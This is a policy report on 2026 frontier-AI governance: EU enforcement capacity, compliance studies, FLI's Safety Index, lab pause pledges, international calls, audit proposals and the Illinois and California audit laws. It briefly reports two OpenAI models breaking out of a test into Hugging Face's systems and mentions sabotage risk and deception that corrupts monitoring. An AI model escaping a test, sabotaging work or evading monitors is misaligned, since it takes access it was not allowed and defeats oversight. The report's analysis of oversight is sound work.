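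The main doubt is about capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If the AI Office finds out about incidents this way, it will struggle to tell whether the developers of the most advanced models are following their frameworks.

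### Evidence on whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. They then searched for public evidence on each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 75.6% of the items and settled the rest with their colleagues.

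The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The Forum's members are also the large labs whose business the commitments fit best, so the gap doesn't show that membership makes companies behave better.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score on this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company got full marks on the three indicators. The other five companies could therefore score at most 66.7% each, which limits the average to 20.8%.

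A low score may mean that a company disclosed little rather than that it broke its commitments, and there are good reasons not to disclose security details. Other scores are too generous, since companies that make no audio or images earned full marks for labelling them, and a company could get credit for one helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the same goal. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Its firmest finding is that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public could not tell whether they were keeping many of their promises.

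FLI's *AI Safety Index* covers more recent conduct and is broader in scope. For the July 2026 edition, FLI collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June, and five of the companies answered its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

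The grades for safety frameworks alone ran from a B− for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers found the published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Z.ai had not published a framework two years after promising one at Seoul.

These grades are expert opinion, not a measure of compliance. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff could not verify what the companies said. FLI also has a stake in the subject. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, and the panel includes Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted on the 2023 letter. However, the finding that Z.ai has no framework does not depend on anyone's opinion of the company.

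### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training or deploying more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

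The reviewers for FLI's index called such changes a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and made the same charge against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

Anthropic may well be right about what would happen if it stopped alone. But every lab can make the same argument, and then nobody stops. The old promise was valuable in large part because it did not depend on competitors, since a lab is most tempted to continue when a rival is close behind. FLI called for shared protocols in 2023 because of this competitive pressure, and Anthropic's decision is good evidence that FLI was right about the problem.

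By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the index, these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had specified what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

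The EU Code, which Anthropic signed, has stricter wording. It bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they have found unacceptable, regardless of what rivals do. But Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how much the Code restrains it depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge those criteria.

### Formal standards and the latest pledges

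International standards could supply the common thresholds that the Code leaves out. The three standards bodies that offered help in 2023 issued a joint Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025, which is separate from the companies' Seoul commitments. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists the statement's four pledges, none of which is to write a standard for frontier models: to consider social effects when writing standards, to study how standards affect human rights, to involve more groups, and to help build expertise.

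Labs can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It covers how organisations manage AI in general, so it applies to a hospital using a diagnostic program as well as to OpenAI, and it sets no threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release. The Code's drafters hoped their chapter would be a starting point for global standards, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might shape what the rest of the world expects of developers.

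Governments and companies were still promising to write common rules in November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", supported by common technical standards. This is close to FLI's request, except that governments would join the labs and experts in writing the rules. The signatories name several earlier efforts they are building on, including the companies' Seoul commitments, but not the 2023 letter.

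Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the signatories of the Paris Call as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China are not on the list. The call is not binding. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that it provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak.

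Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

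The compact is still only a proposal, and Burnham has not decided who would carry out the checks. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, where most of the leading labs are, but their inclusion will also make agreement harder to reach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation of AI because it fears harm to innovation.

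## What became of the independent audits

The EU Code leaves developers to judge whether they have kept to their own frameworks, a task FLI had wanted to give to outside experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for how those experts might do it. Its co-authors include Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on its letter, and employees of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain work if audits became compulsory.

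Under their definition, an auditor verifies a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". If a company says its filters block 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, an auditor can verify the figure by repeating the test, but needs a standard to judge whether 99% is good enough.

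### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think an audit of one model can be correct and still mislead people about the company. The public chatbot may be well guarded while staff use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards. The company may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when software breaks the task into smaller steps. And a thief who copies the model weights can run the model without the public product's filters.

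The auditor would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and governance. Records of computer use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews can show whether the people responsible for safety are able to delay a release.

These audits would require far more access than most evaluators had in 2025, when they could usually only send prompts to a model and read the answers. Depending on the depth of the audit, the company would give auditors access to model weights, training data, incident reports and meeting notes. To prevent leaks, auditors could work on the company's premises or in a secure computing environment that hides each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor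 should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Most of the proposed safeguards for independence come from accounting. The lead auditor must not own shares in the audited company, and payment must not depend on the result. The auditing firm must keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client. People must wait for a period before moving between auditor and lab.

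The main objection to letting developers pay for their audits is that an auditor wants to be hired again next year, even if its fee is fixed. Accounting firms often limit the share of their income that comes from one client to 10% or 15%, but this would be hard for AI auditors because there are few frontier labs. A firm that audited only these labs, for equal fees, would need seven clients to stay under 15%, and FLI's index of leading developers covers only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

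### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's own claims, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
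| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; safety records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

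At level 1, the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements. At level 4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat, as inspectors do under arms control treaties. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

Level 1 was the highest level that audits had reached by December 2025. One of the earliest examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The researchers expected level 2 to become possible in the first half of 2026. They described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time, but thought that with prompt investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. The hardest problem is showing that the company has hidden nothing, since an employee can carry model weights out of a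 data centre on a USB stick.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at level 4 that a lab's safeguards are very poor. To meet the letter's test of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", a lab would need a favourable conclusion and a high level of assurance, and nobody can yet provide that level.

### Private or public auditors

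Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology, and that leaving all auditing to the state would give it too much power over AI. Governments would set the minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

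*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues for a larger state role. It compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and accounting. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. For example, the US government takes part in every stage of certifying an aircraft but leaves most testing of radio devices to private firms.

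Following this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors would handle governance, most security checks, and tests that need only the model's answers.

As they acknowledge, their study shows who audits each industry but doesn't assess how well the audits are done. Aviation is also an awkward example to follow, because public regulators can defer too much to a manufacturer, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of this. The argument for public auditors is strongest for weapons tests, where the auditor may need a security clearance, and Brundage and colleagues accept that governments will probably have to be involved at level 4. The remaining dispute is therefore about who should look inside the models at levels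 2 and 3.

Both plans face a shortage of auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of auditing staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialize in evaluating frontier AI for safety, more than 100 of them at the UK's institute. They propose having large professional firms lead audits and hire specialists as subcontractors, and training academics to help. They think there is probably enough talent to audit all frontier developers at the lower levels. If they are right, the shortage is a reason to start with modest audits rather than wait.

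### How the audit duty reached Illinois

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an annual third-party audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

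Illinois was the first state to add an independent audit requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026). Both already publish frameworks, so complying costs them less than it costs a rival without one.

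The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From that day, a large developer must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency identifying itself and its main owners. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish a framework and hire an auditor, though a company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The statute requires the company to retain an auditor annually but sets no deadline for the audit report,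 so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or even 2029.

#### The auditor and the report

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm that has hired such experts could qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

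These rules are much looser than those Brundage and colleagues propose. The developer chooses its auditor, and the Act sets up no system for accrediting auditors and no waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. It also doesn't limit an auditor's income from one client, so a firm could audit the same lab every year and earn most of its income from that lab.

The developer has to provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The Act does not expressly promise access to the model itself. The auditor then writes a report covering:

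- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks, and any material deviations, with reasons and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the state's attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in the version they receive too, so they may know less about the findings than the company does.

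A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and at $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost about as much as the maximum first penalty, so the fine alone is a weak reason to pay for a thorough audit. The Act gives neither the auditor nor the state the power to stop a release because of a bad report.

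#### What an audit would establish

For example, a developer that earned $600 million in 2027 and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be above both thresholds, so in 2028 it would publish a framework and hire an auditor. The framework might define a model as dangerous if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Company biologists would check this with 200 questions before each release, and two executives would have to approve the result.

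The auditor can verify that the framework covers the ten topics in the Act, that the biologists asked all 200 questions, and that both executives signed. If one executive signed a week after the release, the auditor should report this as a deviation, and the attorney general would have grounds to sue.

But a finding of substantial compliance is about the company's conduct, not the safety of its model. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 200 questions are enough, or whether "a novice" is the right threshold when the model might be far more useful to a trained biologist. The Act requires a framework to describe how the company sets its thresholds and reduces risk, but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A developer that carefully follows weak rules would therefore pass, while one that sometimes breaks strict rules might not.

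An ambitious auditor could go somewhat further, because the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has announced that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, checking compliance arguably means checking whether that is true. But the Act excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so the auditor may only have to check whether the developer had good reason to believe the claim.

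The audit does not cover the Act's separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, or harms outside the definition of "catastrophic risk". That term means a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time would therefore not count. If the same developer had earned $450 million, it would not need an audit, although its model would be just as dangerous.

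The Illinois General Assembly told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for auditing in general, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for judging frontier AI. Illinois avoids this problem by making the company's own framework a large part of the test, so audits can begin before anyone agrees on how safe a model should be. As under the EU Code, however, each developer writes many of its own rules.

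### California's vetting of auditors

Illinois requires audits but has no system for vetting auditors. California has begun to build one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models and systems.

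The second scheme is voluntary. According to a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency will direct the scheme from 1 January 2027, and the organisations must have appropriate expertise. A more ambitious earlier version would have set up a state commission to write the criteria for assessments, according to a paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set of standards would have covered compliance with California law, and a more advanced set would have recognised systems that went well beyond it. The advanced standards could have filled the gap in Illinois, where auditors have no public standard for judging safety.

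OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's legislation, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the organisation Fathom sponsored SB 813. A Fathom employee also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

An Illinois developer could choose an auditor from California's registry as evidence of the auditor's competence, but would not have to. The first Illinois audits may begin a year before the registry exists. Virginia has so far provided only for a study, under HB 797.

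Congress has not passed a law requiring audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals pending in December, each of which would create a federal regulator, set up evaluations of frontier models and leave stronger state laws in force. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is closer to what Stein and colleagues recommend than to Illinois's use of private auditors. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and these government evaluators might not qualify.
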